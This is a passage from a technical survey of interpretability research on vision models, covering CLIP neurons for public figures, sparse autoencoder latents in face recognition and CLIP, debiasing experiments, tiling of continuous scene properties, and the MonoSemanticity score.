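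*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes neurons in CLIP that respond to particular public figures and fictional characters. The researchers studied individual neurons, not autoencoder features, in versions of CLIP that use convolutional networks instead of vision transformers. One neuron responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him and the written word "spider". The researchers liken it to a human neuron that responded to photographs of Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. By contrast, a face neuron in InceptionV1 responds to photographed faces but not significantly to drawings or text.

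This range makes it unlikely that the Spider-Man neuron detects a photographic style. But a neuron that responds to writing may also fire on a photograph because of a caption or a name badge. Writing can even override the rest of the picture when CLIP classifies it. When Goh and colleagues wrote "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat, CLIP classified it as an iPod with 95.5 percent confidence. A test of whether CLIP recognises someone's face therefore has to use photographs that don't contain the person's name.

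The most thorough case study is of a Donald Trump neuron, which the researchers found in every CLIP model they examined. They collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees and labelled them by hand. Of the images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations, over 90 percent related to Trump. The neuron's name is much less accurate at lower activations, where it also fired for associates such as Mike Pence.

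Goh and colleagues also searched for photographs of Trump and ten other well-known people "giving a speech at a microphone", kept only those with a clear view of the face, and compared each person's median activation. Trump's was the highest, and the others roughly followed how closely one would associate each person with him. A microphone can't explain those differences, but the others were famous people such as Barack Obama and Jeff Bezos rather than people who look like Trump, so a less specific response to his hair or colouring could also have produced the top score.

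CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with combinations of neurons rather than a dedicated neuron for each person. For example, the Trump neuron helps represent Pence. The researchers found no neuron for Jennifer Aniston, but they found one for the television series *Friends* that fires for her. A unit that reliably fires on an actor may therefore represent a programme the actor appeared in.

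An SAE might recover a separate direction for someone like Pence, whom no single neuron represents, and might also connect the person's name with their face. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that also accepts images. They report that the latents generalise to images, although they trained the autoencoders only on text. A latent for a politician's name could therefore also respond to photographs of the politician, but showing this for a particular person would require testing the latent on photographs of that person with no name visible.

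*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to how such latents are named. Its example is the Golden Gate Bridge latent, which activates mostly on things unrelated to the bridge. A latent named after a politician could have the same problem if it activated mostly on the politician's party or country.

### Relationships, emotions and a misleading label

Fry's catalogue includes a latent for mothers with babies and another for repeated identical people or animals. Daujotas lists latents for emotions, human relationships, pairs and groups of people. If these labels are accurate, the latents represent something about how the people in a picture relate to one another.

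However, the names come mainly from the images that activate each latent most strongly, and there may be simpler explanations. A latent named for mothers with babies might respond to any large figure close to a small one. Testing it on photographs of fathers with babies, and of women beside children of the same size but not touching them, would help to separate these possibilities. A latent named for identical people might instead respond to matching uniforms.

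A latent called "happiness" responds at best to signs of happiness. Goh and colleagues found a CLIP neuron that responds both to smiles and to words such as "joy", and another that responds to surprise even when most of the face is hidden. They stress that such neurons respond to cues that don't reliably show what the person in the picture feels.

Daujotas used Google's Gemini model to name latents automatically, and a reader of that work described a more serious labelling problem. The reader found a latent that seemed to respond to casual photographs of trans women in nice dresses, but Gemini had labelled it "Harmful stereotypes". Because that label is a judgement rather than a description, nobody could use it to predict which new images would activate the latent. The reader's description may be partly wrong too, since a photograph doesn't show whether someone is trans. "Casual photographs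 of people in dresses" would be safer, though perhaps too broad.

Daujotas suggested that people might ban certain latents when generating images, and a latent called "Harmful stereotypes" would be an obvious candidate. Because of the error, banning it could keep a group of people out of the generated images, even though the person who banned it believed they were protecting that group.

### Latents in face recognition models

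Face recognition models are a natural place to look for latents that represent individuals, because they are trained to tell people apart. Such a model turns a cropped face into a vector called a template, often with 512 entries. Two photographs count as showing the same person if the cosine similarity of their templates is above a threshold. *Investigating the Interpretability of Biometric Face Templates Using Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) fitted sparse autoencoders to these templates. *FaceMINT* (Rot, Jutreša and colleagues, 2025) then compared several kinds of autoencoder on two models, AdaFace and SwinFace, using about 17 million face images.

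They found latents that fired for only one person but excluded them from further study, because they wanted features that generalise and regarded memorisation of the training set as a separate problem. The best candidates for identity latents therefore remain untested. Such a latent might recognise a person in any photograph, or it might respond only to similar photographs from one event.

Rot and colleagues instead focused on latents that fired on hundreds or thousands of images. Two examiners inspected up to 256 top-activating images for each latent and accepted a name only if they agreed on it. The 16 latents presented in the paper include ones for infants, baseball caps, eyeglasses, older men with beards, bald white men and young Asian men. Only a small proportion of the latents in these dictionaries had an obvious interpretation.

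The researchers then asked 89 people to say in their own words what the top images for 11 of these latents had in common. About 98 percent of answers matched "infants", and the same proportion matched "bald white men". Only 25 percent matched "squinting", 19 percent "red cheeks" and 17 percent "large forehead". The names for subtle facial features were much less well supported than those for obvious ones, even though two examiners had agreed on all the names.

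Rot and colleagues also edited photographs to remove the feature each latent was thought to detect. Removing baseball caps lowered the average activation of the cap latent from 1.52 to zero, and removing beards lowered that of the "older men, beards" latent from 1.67 to zero. These effects are large, but each comes from only 16 pairs of images. They show that the latents depend on the cap or the beard, but not that the other parts of the names are right. For "bald white men", for example, the researchers added hair, which tests whether the latent depends on baldness but not whether it depends on the person being white or a man.

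Removing the bindi, a mark worn on the forehead, from 62 images lowered the activation of the latent named after it from 1.73 to 0.39. The remaining activation must come from something else, possibly the identity of the women, because the latent's top 256 images show only 41 people, and 92 of the images are of one person. For the "dark hair" latent, 106 of the top 256 images show one person. By contrast, the top images for "bald white men" show 246 people, with at most three images of any one person.

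On average, a latent's top images show 144 different people, compared with 196 for the images that activate it least. Rot and colleagues conclude that their latents are only marginally more focused on identity than a random sample. Latents vary widely, though, and one with the same person in over a third of its top images needs a closer look before anyone names it after what that person wears.

In *SCOUT*, Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by removing repeated appearances of the same person from the top images. They trained autoencoders with 8,192 latents on templates from four face recognition models, with an average of 32 latents active per face. To find a latent for baldness, they used CLIP to pick the 1,024 faces that best matched descriptions such as "bald person" and the 1,024 that matched least, then looked for latents that fired much more often on the first set.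 A latent qualified only if CLIP also judged at least 80 percent of its 10,000 top images to show the concept.

For each concept, Todorov and colleagues then moved templates along the latent's direction and used a separate model to turn the changed templates back into pictures. For eyeglasses, CLIP's score for the concept could rise by 0.93 while the template's similarity to the original was still 0.90. For "East Asian", the greatest rise was 0.53, by which point similarity had fallen to 0.76. This makes sense if a face recognition model uses features associated with ethnicity to tell people apart, whereas it should ignore glasses. But the researchers used CLIP both to choose the latents and to score the results. They used different descriptions for the two steps, which protects against quirks of wording but not against mistakes that CLIP makes consistently.

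They also checked whether any single latent direction could stop a model from recognising someone. They changed one template in each pair and counted how often the model missed a true match. The largest increase in the miss rate across all directions and all four models was 0.50 percentage points, from 0.23 to 0.73 percent.

Geometry explains much of this result, so a single latent may still carry a person's identity. The researchers added a direction of length 1 to templates that also have length 1. If the two are at right angles, the new template is 45 degrees from the old one, and their similarity is 0.71. A similarity of 0.60 between two photographs of the same person would then fall to about 0.42, still well above the thresholds of 0.25 and 0.2 that Rot and colleagues give for their two models. A random direction would usually have about the same effect, since most directions in a 512-dimensional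 space are nearly at right angles to any given template. A more informative test would be to add a latent suspected of carrying one person's identity to a stranger's template and see whether the model mistakes the stranger for that person.

### Gender, age and race in CLIP

Several groups have tried to reduce social bias in CLIP by finding latents for demographic traits and switching them off. This also tests whether the latents represent those traits, because switching off a gender latent should affect how CLIP handles gender more than switching off a random latent.

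An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, trained autoencoders on CLIP's vectors for FairFace, a collection of faces labelled by gender, age and race. They didn't use the labels in training, but needed them afterwards to choose latents. For each group, they looked for latents that fired on at least 90 percent of its faces and on less than 90 percent of any other group's, then took the one with the highest average activation. This rule is loose, because a latent that fired on 91 percent of women and 89 percent of men would qualify as a latent for women.

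They then gave CLIP neutral descriptions, such as occupations, and used a measure called Max Skew to assess the mix of faces it retrieved. Max Skew is higher when the mix of groups is less even. The table gives Max Skew, multiplied by 100, for tests in which the autoencoder's reconstruction fully replaced CLIP's image vector.

| Skew measured | Random latents off | Gender latents off | Age latents off | Race latents off |
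|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 10.6 | 10.5 | 9.2 | 11.3 |
| Age | 90.1 | 89.9 | 72.7 | 87.8 |
| Race | 57.6 | 56.8 | 63.0 | 43.5 |

The age and race latents clearly passed this control, but the gender latents reduced gender skew no more than random ones did. An and colleagues nevertheless describe the targeted latents as consistently better than random ones. Their gender latents in CLIP's text encoder worked and had little effect on other traits, so the problem seems specific to images.

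The reconstruction itself probably accounts for most of the improvement in gender skew. In a related comparison, the skew fell from 18.8 with CLIP's original vectors to 10.6 with full reconstruction, the same value as with random latents switched off. Accuracy on an easy ten-class image test also fell, from 99.5 to 59.1 percent. The autoencoder apparently lost much of the information CLIP normally uses, including some about gender. In their main experiments, the researchers mix the reconstruction with the original vector, which preserves most of the accuracy but brings back some of the bias.

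The traits also overlap. Switching off the age latents lowered gender skew, and An and colleagues found that 40 percent of their age latents were skewed toward one gender. When they trained an autoencoder on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, a latent for women also responded to hairstyle. Gender and hair vary together there, so training does little to separate them.

Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, found that whether switching off latents reduces bias can depend on which latents are chosen. They measured how far the gender mix of CLIP's search results on CelebA differed from that of the whole collection, with zero meaning no difference. CLIP alone scored 0.114. When they trained a classifier to predict gender from the latents and switched off the ones it relied on most, the bias increased to 0.260.

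They did better with latents whose values differed most between images of men and women. Switching these off lowered the bias score to 0.061, but it also damaged CLIP's ability to classify hair colour. Accuracy on the group it handled worst fell from 0.755 to 0.528, where guessing gives 0.5. Bărbălau and colleagues got a better compromise by using the latents' encoder weights to find a gender direction and removing that direction from CLIP's vector, without reconstructing the vector. With an adjustment to protect hair colour, this gave a bias score of 0.079 and almost no loss of accuracy (0.752).

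These results suggest that the latents contain usable information about gender, spread over several latents and mixed with other traits. They don't show that any single latent is "the gender latent". The labels in these datasets record how a person looks to an annotator, so even a latent that matched the labels perfectly would track perceived gender or race, which can differ from how people identify themselves.

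### How to test a latent for one person

None of the autoencoder studies has yet shown that a latent responds specifically to one person across varied photographs. A proper test would use pictures of that person at different ages, in different settings and in different media, with lookalikes as controls. For example, the following images would help to distinguish a latent that represents Tom Baker from two obvious alternatives.

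| Image, with no names visible | If it represents Baker | If it represents his costume | If it represents *Doctor Who* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker in old age, in ordinary clothes | fires | silent | may fire |
| A lookalike in ordinary clothes | silent | silent | silent |
| Another man in Baker's scarf | silent | fires | fires |
| Another actor who played the Doctor, in his own costume | silent | silent | fires |

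Drawings of Baker would show whether the latent depends on photographic detail. His written name on a plain background would show whether it also responds to text. A latent in CLIP could respond to the name when one in a face recognition model does not, because only CLIP learned to connect names with pictures, so this difference would not count against either latent.

The test also needs enough photographs, because a large dictionary offers many chances for a false match. If each of 65,536 latents fired at random on 1 percent of images, about seven would fire on both of any two photographs of Baker. With three photographs, the chance that at least one latent would fire on all three is only about 6 percent. Real latents don't fire at random, and photographs from the same event share clothes and lighting, so the true risk is higher. Researchers should therefore choose the latent using one set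 of photographs and test it on another set from different occasions.

Even if every individual latent failed the test, the model could still represent the person. Some of Rot and colleagues' autoencoders rebuilt face templates almost perfectly from a few hundred active latents, so together the latents must contain nearly everything the model uses to recognise someone. That information may lie in a combination of general traits instead of a unit for each person, as it does for most of the people CLIP recognises. Researchers could test this with the same photographs by checking whether a fixed combination of latents distinguishes Baker from the lookalikes.

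## Scene properties: light, depth, layout and quantity

Rot and colleagues could test a latent for baseball caps by editing the cap out of a photograph. Sand also fills particular patches of an image, so Stevens and colleagues could suppress a "sand" latent there in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Nobody can edit out dusk in the same way, because it changes the sky, the colour of every object and the length of every shadow.

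Many scene properties, such as brightness, depth and crowding, vary by degree, whereas an object such as a cap is either present or absent. The images that activate a latent most strongly may therefore show only one end of the property's range, or a narrow part of it.

Other properties are visible only from many patches together. For example, no single patch of a photograph of three koalas shows that there are three. An SAE trained on patch tokens encodes each token separately, so it can find such a property only if the vision model has combined information from many patches into individual tokens. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) attributes the splitting of visual concepts to this separate encoding, and proposes an SAE that models how the codes of different patches depend on one another.

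Adding objects to a picture usually also changes how much of it they cover, how far they spread and how tightly they are packed. Daujotas's latents for number and the latent for "three" that Han and colleagues found could be responding to any of these instead of number. *NumerosityVLM* (2026), a counting benchmark for models that process images and text, consists of generated pictures of up to 100 apples, butterflies or other objects on a white background. For each picture, it records the area of the individual objects, their total area, the area of the smallest convex outline around them all, and how sparsely they are spread.

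One set of pictures can't vary the number of objects while fixing both their size and their total area, because total area is the number of objects multiplied by the area of each. Going from three apples to six must change either the total area or the size of the apples. A latent for number would have to respond the same way in a set that fixes total area and in another that fixes size.

### Local and global latents in CLIP

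In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) asked how much of an image a latent draws on, which they call its information scope. A latent named "dog" might combine evidence from the whole animal or respond to a small area of fur. They trained autoencoders on patch tokens from the last layer of three CLIP models, with about 30 latents active per token.

Their test compares two almost identical crops. They enlarge an image until it has one more row and one more column of patches than the model accepts, then cut one crop from the top left corner and another from the bottom right. The Base model takes 14 by 14 patches, so its two crops share an area of 13 by 13 patches with identical pixels. The crops differ only in the positions of these patches and in the strip around the edge. A latent that depends on the content of a patch should be active on the same shared patches in both crops.

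For each latent, the researchers use the five images that activate it most strongly. They rescale each activation map so that its values sum to 1, then compute the earth mover's distance between each image's two maps. This distance is the least work needed to turn one map into the other by moving activation between patches, where work is the amount moved times the distance. They divide it by the diagonal of the shared area and average over the five images to get the contextual dependency score.

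Suppose all of a latent's activation is on one patch in the first crop and on the patch five places to its right in the second. The distance is 5 and the diagonal is 13 × √2 ≈ 18.4, so the score is 5 / 18.4 ≈ 0.27. If the activation doesn't move, the score is zero.

Most latents had low scores, but some formed separate peaks at higher scores. Ro and colleagues placed a cutoff between the low scores and these peaks for each model, at 0.14, 0.20 and 0.13 respectively.

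| CLIP model | Latents | Local | Global | Share global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 24,576 | 17,329 | 7,247 | 29% |
| Large | 32,768 | 27,887 | 4,881 | 15% |
| Large, higher resolution | 32,768 | 22,323 | 10,445 | 32% |

They found a similar separation in DINOv2, SigLIP 2 and DeiT III, a classifier trained on labelled images.

The name "global" can mislead, because the score measures whether a latent's activation moves, not how far it spreads. A latent for overcast light that was equally active on every patch would score close to zero and count as local. Some latents for scene properties could therefore be in the larger, local group.

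The global group seems to consist largely of latents for outlier tokens, the unusually long patch vectors that Darcet and colleagues found to hold information about the whole image. In the Base model, the group's average activation was 83.5 on outliers and 1.7 on other tokens. The outliers move between patches when the crop shifts, which would explain the high scores. These findings are consistent with global latents carrying information about the whole image, but they don't identify that information. In the examples the researchers show, the top images for global latents tend to have less in common than those for local ones. The table therefore doesn't establish that 15 to 32 percent of latents represent nameable properties such as dusk.

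Ro and colleagues also subtracted each group's contribution from CLIP's patch tokens and trained linear models on what was left. For the Base model, removing the local latents lowered the segmentation score, which measures how well predicted regions overlap the true ones, from 25.9 to 11.7. Removing the global latents barely changed it, at 26.0. Depth error rose from 0.88 to 0.95 without the local latents and fell to 0.86 without the global ones.

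In the depth test, the researchers attached CLIP's unaltered class token to every patch, so information about the whole image was still available without the global latents. This may explain why depth, a property of the whole scene, doesn't seem to need them. The local group is also two to six times as large as the global one, so some of its greater effect may come from removing more latents.

### What three tasks draw on in DINOv2

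In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from the tasks instead. They trained an autoencoder with 32,000 latents on a Base-size DINOv2 with registers, using 1.4 million ImageNet images. Each image gives 261 tokens (256 patches, four registers and the class token), and an average of eight latents are active per token. Each dictionary direction has to be a weighted average of real activations, which makes the dictionary more stable between training runs. The reconstructions explain over 88 percent of the variance.

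A linear model can perform all three tasks from DINOv2's tokens, and the researchers used this to find which latents each task uses. Such a model multiplies each token by a set of weights. Since a reconstructed token is a sum of latent directions, the model's output is also a sum, with one contribution from each latent. If a latent's average activation is 0.2 and one unit of its direction adds 3 to the score for "rabbit", its average contribution is 0.6. Ranking latents by their average contribution is exact for the reconstruction, but it describes the attached linear model and not DINOv2's own processing.

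Classification used the largest part of the dictionary. For several animal classes, one of the three most important latents was what Fel and colleagues call an "Elsewhere" latent. The one for rabbits is active across most of the picture except on the rabbit. It stops being active when the researchers mask the rabbit, so it is not a background latent. A map of where it is active would direct the reader to the wrong part of the image, as would a map of the "Despair" latent that Han and colleagues traced to spilled pills.

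The top 50 latents for segmentation, which assigns every part of an image to a category, were all active along the edges of things such as ears, limbs or towers. Their directions were also unusually similar to one another.

The latents for depth were harder to identify. Fel and colleagues altered images to remove some clues to distance and keep others, for example by blurring shadows or retaining only fine detail, and recorded how the 100 most important latents responded. They distinguished three groups, which responded to perspective, such as converging lines; to shadows and gradual changes in light; and to abrupt changes between detailed and smooth areas. Some latents responded to a mixture of these.

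These groups respond to cues that the linear model uses to estimate distance, but none of them represents "far away" itself. A latent for soft shadows, for example, could be just as useful for judging the weather. A latent's importance for a task is therefore weak evidence that it represents what the task measures.

The best candidates for properties of the whole scene were on the registers, where DINOv2 stores global information. Hundreds of latents fired only on the registers, while just one fired only on the class token. The top images for these register latents share motion blur, a style of lighting, light reflected through water, wide-angle distortion or an artistic style. These labels come from looking at images, so they may not describe exactly what the latents respond to. Still, registers have no position in the image, so it makes sense to find properties without an outline there.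 Training an autoencoder only on DINOv2's patch tokens would leave the registers out.

Three latents in the dictionary fired throughout the dataset and indicated whether a token came from the left, right or bottom of the picture. In DINOv2's early layers, a linear model could recover a patch's exact position almost perfectly. By the last layers, the remaining position information was close to a flat, two-dimensional map.

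### Directions or landmarks

Fel and colleagues began by assuming the linear representation hypothesis, under which each input activates only a few of many nearly perpendicular directions. Several of their results fit this poorly. The directions in their dictionary are more alike than random ones, and those that matter for one task lie in a small part of the space. The position latents are active almost everywhere. Some pairs of directions are nearly opposite, such as those for white and black shirts, so two latents describe opposite ends of one scale.

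They therefore propose that a token is a sum of weighted averages, which they call the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. Each average mixes a few landmarks of the same kind. A token from a picture of a rabbit might be

(0.8 rabbit + 0.2 fox) + (0.7 brown + 0.3 white) + (0.9 near + 0.1 far).

The weights in each bracket can't be negative and must add up to 1. If "near" were a direction, a token could have any amount of it, but under these constraints it is a landmark that a token can only approach by giving up some of "far". Pushing a token past the landmark produces an activation that no image would cause.

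The design of a vision transformer gives the proposal some support. An attention step has several parallel parts, called heads. Each head outputs a weighted average of vectors from the tokens, and the layer adds these outputs together. This sum has exactly the required form, but each layer then adds it to the residual stream and processes the result further.

The researchers also found that a straight line between two tokens quickly leaves the region where real tokens lie, while a path through neighbouring tokens stays close to it. Ten landmarks per image were enough to rebuild its tokens more accurately than the SAE did. This comparison somewhat favours the landmarks, because they are chosen separately for each image, while the SAE uses one dictionary for all images.

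Some of the evidence also concerns the dictionary more than DINOv2. Directions built from averages of real activations may resemble one another because the activations do. Fel and colleagues say their results are compatible with the hypothesis but don't prove it. They also point out that, if the hypothesis is true, the activations of one layer generally don't determine the landmarks, because different sets of landmarks can produce the same activations. Researchers would need attention weights or earlier layers to choose between the sets.

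### How several latents could share the time of day

Suppose a vision model represents time of day as a circle in two dimensions, with noon at (1, 0), 6 pm at (0, 1), midnight at (−1, 0) and 6 am at (0, −1). Latents can't be negative, so an SAE could cover the circle with four latents, one for each of these times. It would reconstruct 3 pm, at (0.71, 0.71), by setting the noon and 6 pm latents to 0.71 each, which gives an L1 penalty of 1.41.

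With eight latents, the SAE could have one for 3 pm itself. The penalty for that hour would fall to 1, so the sparsity penalty favours the finer division. Part of the afternoon would then look like this:

| Time in the image | Noon latent | 3 pm latent | 6 pm latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1:30 pm | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 3 pm | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4:30 pm | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 6 pm | 0 | 0 | 1 |

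Dividing up a continuous property in this way is called tiling. Each latent would look convincing in a catalogue, because its top images would all show the same time of day. But no single latent would represent time of day as a continuous property, and the number of latents would depend on the size of the dictionary. Daujotas's latents for times of day might be tiles, or his photographs might cluster around a few times, such as sunset.

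Tiling also complicates the tests that work for objects. The noon latent is active from 9 am to 3 pm, so it never fires at night but also misses half the hours between 6 am and 6 pm. Switching it off in a picture taken at 1:30 pm would leave the 3 pm latent at 0.54, so the time of day would still be represented, but by a weaker signal for a later hour.

A simple correlation with the number of objects can miss a latent that responds only to a middle range. If a latent fires only on pictures of four to six objects, and the test pictures contain one to nine objects equally often, its activation has no overall correlation with number. *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense* (2025) studies the units of generative models rather than SAEs fitted to them, but it avoids this problem by plotting each unit's average activity at every number of objects, which would show a preference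 for a middle range. It also measures the correlation for each of the 256 units.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies tiling in detail. A manifold is the curve or curved surface that activations follow as a property changes. An SAE captures the manifold if a small, fixed group of latents is active for every value and their relative strengths give the position. It shatters the manifold if separate latents cover separate ranges with hardly any overlap. Dilution is the intermediate case, where many latents overlap and no small group is enough to capture the manifold.

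In an artificial dataset built from 48 known shapes, capture was best when about four latents were active at once. More active latents led to dilution. The researchers then trained five kinds of SAE on a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, and looked at properties such as years, temperatures and days of the week. Rebuilding these took many more latents than the shapes have dimensions, so dilution was again the best description. Most of the SAEs had some year latents that fired on a particular last digit and others that carried information about the decade.

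When Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved an activation in Llama from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the probabilities of the model's answers also changed smoothly. This shows that the model can use such a curve, but Llama is a language model, so the result isn't direct evidence about light or depth.

The clearest example of tiling in a vision model is the curve neurons in InceptionV1, although together they leave some angles uncovered. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on the same layer and found latents that fill several of these gaps. She presented this as a success because the SAEs had revealed features not visible in single neurons.

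In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) interpret the same latents as fragments of one feature. They grouped latents into blocks that switch on together and found a single block that was active for curves at every angle, with the values inside the block giving the angle. Both descriptions fit the data. Gorton's is useful for asking whether the model detects a particular curve, but the number of curve latents is a poor guide to how many separate things the model represents.

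### The case for keeping latents

An SAE can tile a property without losing it. Bhalla and colleagues argue that an SAE with accurate reconstructions must preserve the property's shape, so the difficulty is in reading that shape from the latents. *Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, a plain-language account from Goodfire, where several of these researchers work, compares single latents to the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant. On this view, researchers should interpret latents in groups.

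Finding the groups is difficult because latents that belong together, such as those for noon and midnight, can point in opposite directions and never fire on the same picture. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a statistical model that gives every pair of latents a coupling, which is positive if the two tend to fire together and negative if they exclude each other, after allowing for how often each one fires and for the influence of the other latents. In Llama, strong couplings of either sign recovered the groups for temperature and colour, whereas similarity between dictionary directions did not reveal the known groups. The researchers call this method a workaround because latents that respond to several things make the pattern less clear.

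A more serious worry is that common continuous properties could use up the SAE's latents. If one more time-of-day latent lowers the loss by 0.001 on half of all images, it lowers the average loss by 0.0005. A latent for a rare object might lower the loss by 0.9, but only on one image in 10,000, which averages 0.00009. Training would therefore favour the time-of-day latent. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, simulated an extreme case in which one common property could absorb latents almost without limit, and an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

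When the same researchers trained SAEs on points on a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as they added dozens of latents. But when the points in their artificial shapes varied in length as well as direction, the SAEs did not tile them, and extra latents soon stopped helping. This is a reason for optimism about time of day, because a real signal for it might well vary in strength, as some photographs show the hour more clearly than others. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case real models resemble.

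A latent for dusk is also useful in practice, because people divide the day into dawn, noon and dusk and may want to find pictures of one of them. It is misleading only if they treat it as the model's whole representation of time of day.

Blocks have produced better evidence about lighting than any catalogue of single latents. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues rendered twelve three-dimensional models, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, while moving an artificial sun around and above them. They searched an autoencoder for DINOv3 for blocks that varied with the sun's position. One block's strength tracked the true amount of light at every height of the sun, and another's tracked the shadows. Both worked for all twelve objects, so neither depends on a particular shape. However, the researchers selected the blocks using the same renderings. Photographs with several light sources would be a harder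 test.

They also degraded DINOv3's activations to test how accurate a reconstruction has to be. Classification and segmentation were almost unaffected with only 80 percent of the variance left, but depth estimation needed about 90 percent to keep 95 percent of its accuracy. Many published SAEs preserve between 80 and 90 percent of the variance, including Fry's at 86 percent. If other encoders behave like DINOv3, such an SAE could preserve what is in a scene but lose some information about its depth.

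## Scoring a latent by how alike its images are

A dictionary like Fry's has 65,536 latents, too many for anyone to judge by looking at images for each one. Researchers can instead have a computer score every latent, which also stops them from showing only the interesting ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* introduced the MonoSemanticity score (MS) for this purpose, and several later studies have used it. A latent has a high MS if the images that activate it are similar according to a second vision model.

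### Calculating the score

The calculation needs a large collection of images, such as the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set.

1. The second model, or scoring encoder, turns each image into a vector. The main experiments use a Base-size DINOv2.
2. For each pair of images, n and m, the similarity sₙₘ is the cosine similarity of their vectors.
3. Rescaling the latent's activations gives each image a value aₙ between 0 (the latent's lowest activation in the collection) and 1 (its highest).
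4. Each pair has a weight equal to the product of its two values, aₙaₘ, which is high only if the latent fires strongly on both images.
5. MS is the weighted average of the similarities:

MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

Both sums run over all pairs of different images. For example, three images might have rescaled activations of 1, 0.5 and 0, with a similarity of 0.8 between the first two. Only that pair has a weight above zero (1 × 0.5 = 0.5), so the score is 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.8.

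An earlier version of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* describes a weighted average in words but prints a formula that divides by the number of pairs. That formula would give the three images a score of 0.4 / 3 = 0.13. Adding 97 images on which the latent does not fire would raise the number of pairs to 4,950 and lower the score to about 0.00008, while the weighted average would stay at 0.8. The printed formula would therefore heavily penalise a latent for firing rarely, even though sparse latents are meant to fire rarely.

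The earlier version reports scores of 1.00, so its results must come from the weighted average. Under the formula printed there, a latent could score 1.00 only if it fired at full strength on every image and all the images were identical. The version published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 corrects the formula, but anyone who implements the score from the earlier text will get very different numbers.

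A collection of 50,000 images has about 1.25 billion pairs. Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, found a way to get exactly the same score without comparing any pairs. It needs three running totals: u, the sum of the latent's rescaled activations; v, the sum of their squares; and w, the sum of the image vectors (each scaled to length 1) multiplied by those activations. Then

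MS = (‖w‖² − v) / (u² − v)

This works because squaring a sum produces every pair twice, plus each image paired with itself, and subtracting v removes the self-pairs. For the three images above, the formula gives (2.05 − 1.25) / (2.25 − 1.25) = 0.8, as before. On 65,536 images, the calculation took 1.2 seconds instead of 25 minutes.

### Scores for neurons and latents

The paper that introduced MS tested autoencoders trained on class tokens from four layers of a Large CLIP model and on its final image vectors. In all five places, the best original neuron scored 0.01. The best latents scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the layer, the width of the dictionary and the type of autoencoder. The best latent usually scored higher in Matryoshka autoencoders than in BatchTopK ones, but the Matryoshka reconstructions explained slightly less of the variance.

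The table shows the results for Matryoshka autoencoders on the final image vectors, with about 20 active latents per image.

| Expansion factor | Best MS | Average MS | Worst MS | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | – |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 66.8% |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 71.6% |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.23 | −0.03 | 74.1% |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.22 | −0.05 | 76.0% |
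| 16 | 0.91 | 0.19 | −0.07 | 77.6% |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.13 | −0.12 | 78.2% |

The average scores are much lower than the best scores. They peak at an expansion factor of 4, and the widest dictionary has a lower average than the narrowest. The widest dictionary still contains more high-scoring latents because it has 64 times as many latents. For the same reason, its best score would probably be higher even if widening the dictionary did not raise the typical latent's score.

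The extreme scores probably come from latents that hardly ever fire. If a latent fires on only two images, its score equals their similarity, so two near-identical photographs are enough for a score of 1.00. Because ‖w‖² can't be negative, a latent that fires equally on n images can't score below −1/(n − 1). A score of −0.12 therefore implies that about nine images or fewer dominate the result.

Rescaling also explains part of the gap between neurons and latents. A neuron's values can be positive or negative, so its typical value after rescaling may be near 0.5 rather than zero. For example, a neuron might have the value 10 on 50 photographs of parrots and about 0 on nearly all of the other 49,950 images, with a minimum of −10. The 1,225 pairs of parrot photographs would each have a weight of 1, while more than a billion other pairs would each have a weight of 0.25. The parrot pairs would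 make up about four millionths of the total weight, so the neuron's score would be almost exactly the average similarity of all images.

This would explain why the neurons' scores hardly vary, with a standard deviation of 0.0004 or less in every layer. A score of 0.01 shows that a neuron is not silent on most images, but not that the images that activate it most strongly are a mixture. For some neurons they are, such as the one that fires for cellphones and rulers.

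Sparser codes score higher but reconstruct less accurately. With one active latent per image, the average MS was 0.37 and the reconstructions explained only 31.3 percent of the variance. With 50, the figures were 0.07 and 74.9 percent. The researchers chose 20 active latents as a compromise. (They give the expansion factor for this comparison as 16, but their values at that setting match the row for factor 1 above.) A higher average score alone therefore does not show that one dictionary is better than another, since it could come from leaving out most of what CLIP represents.

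### Agreement with people

To check MS against human judgement, the researchers recruited 71 people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each of the 1,000 questions showed two grids, each containing the 16 images that most strongly activated one unit. The units were a random mix of latents and original neurons. Three people per question chose the grid whose images looked "more similar and focused on the same thing", and the majority answer counted.

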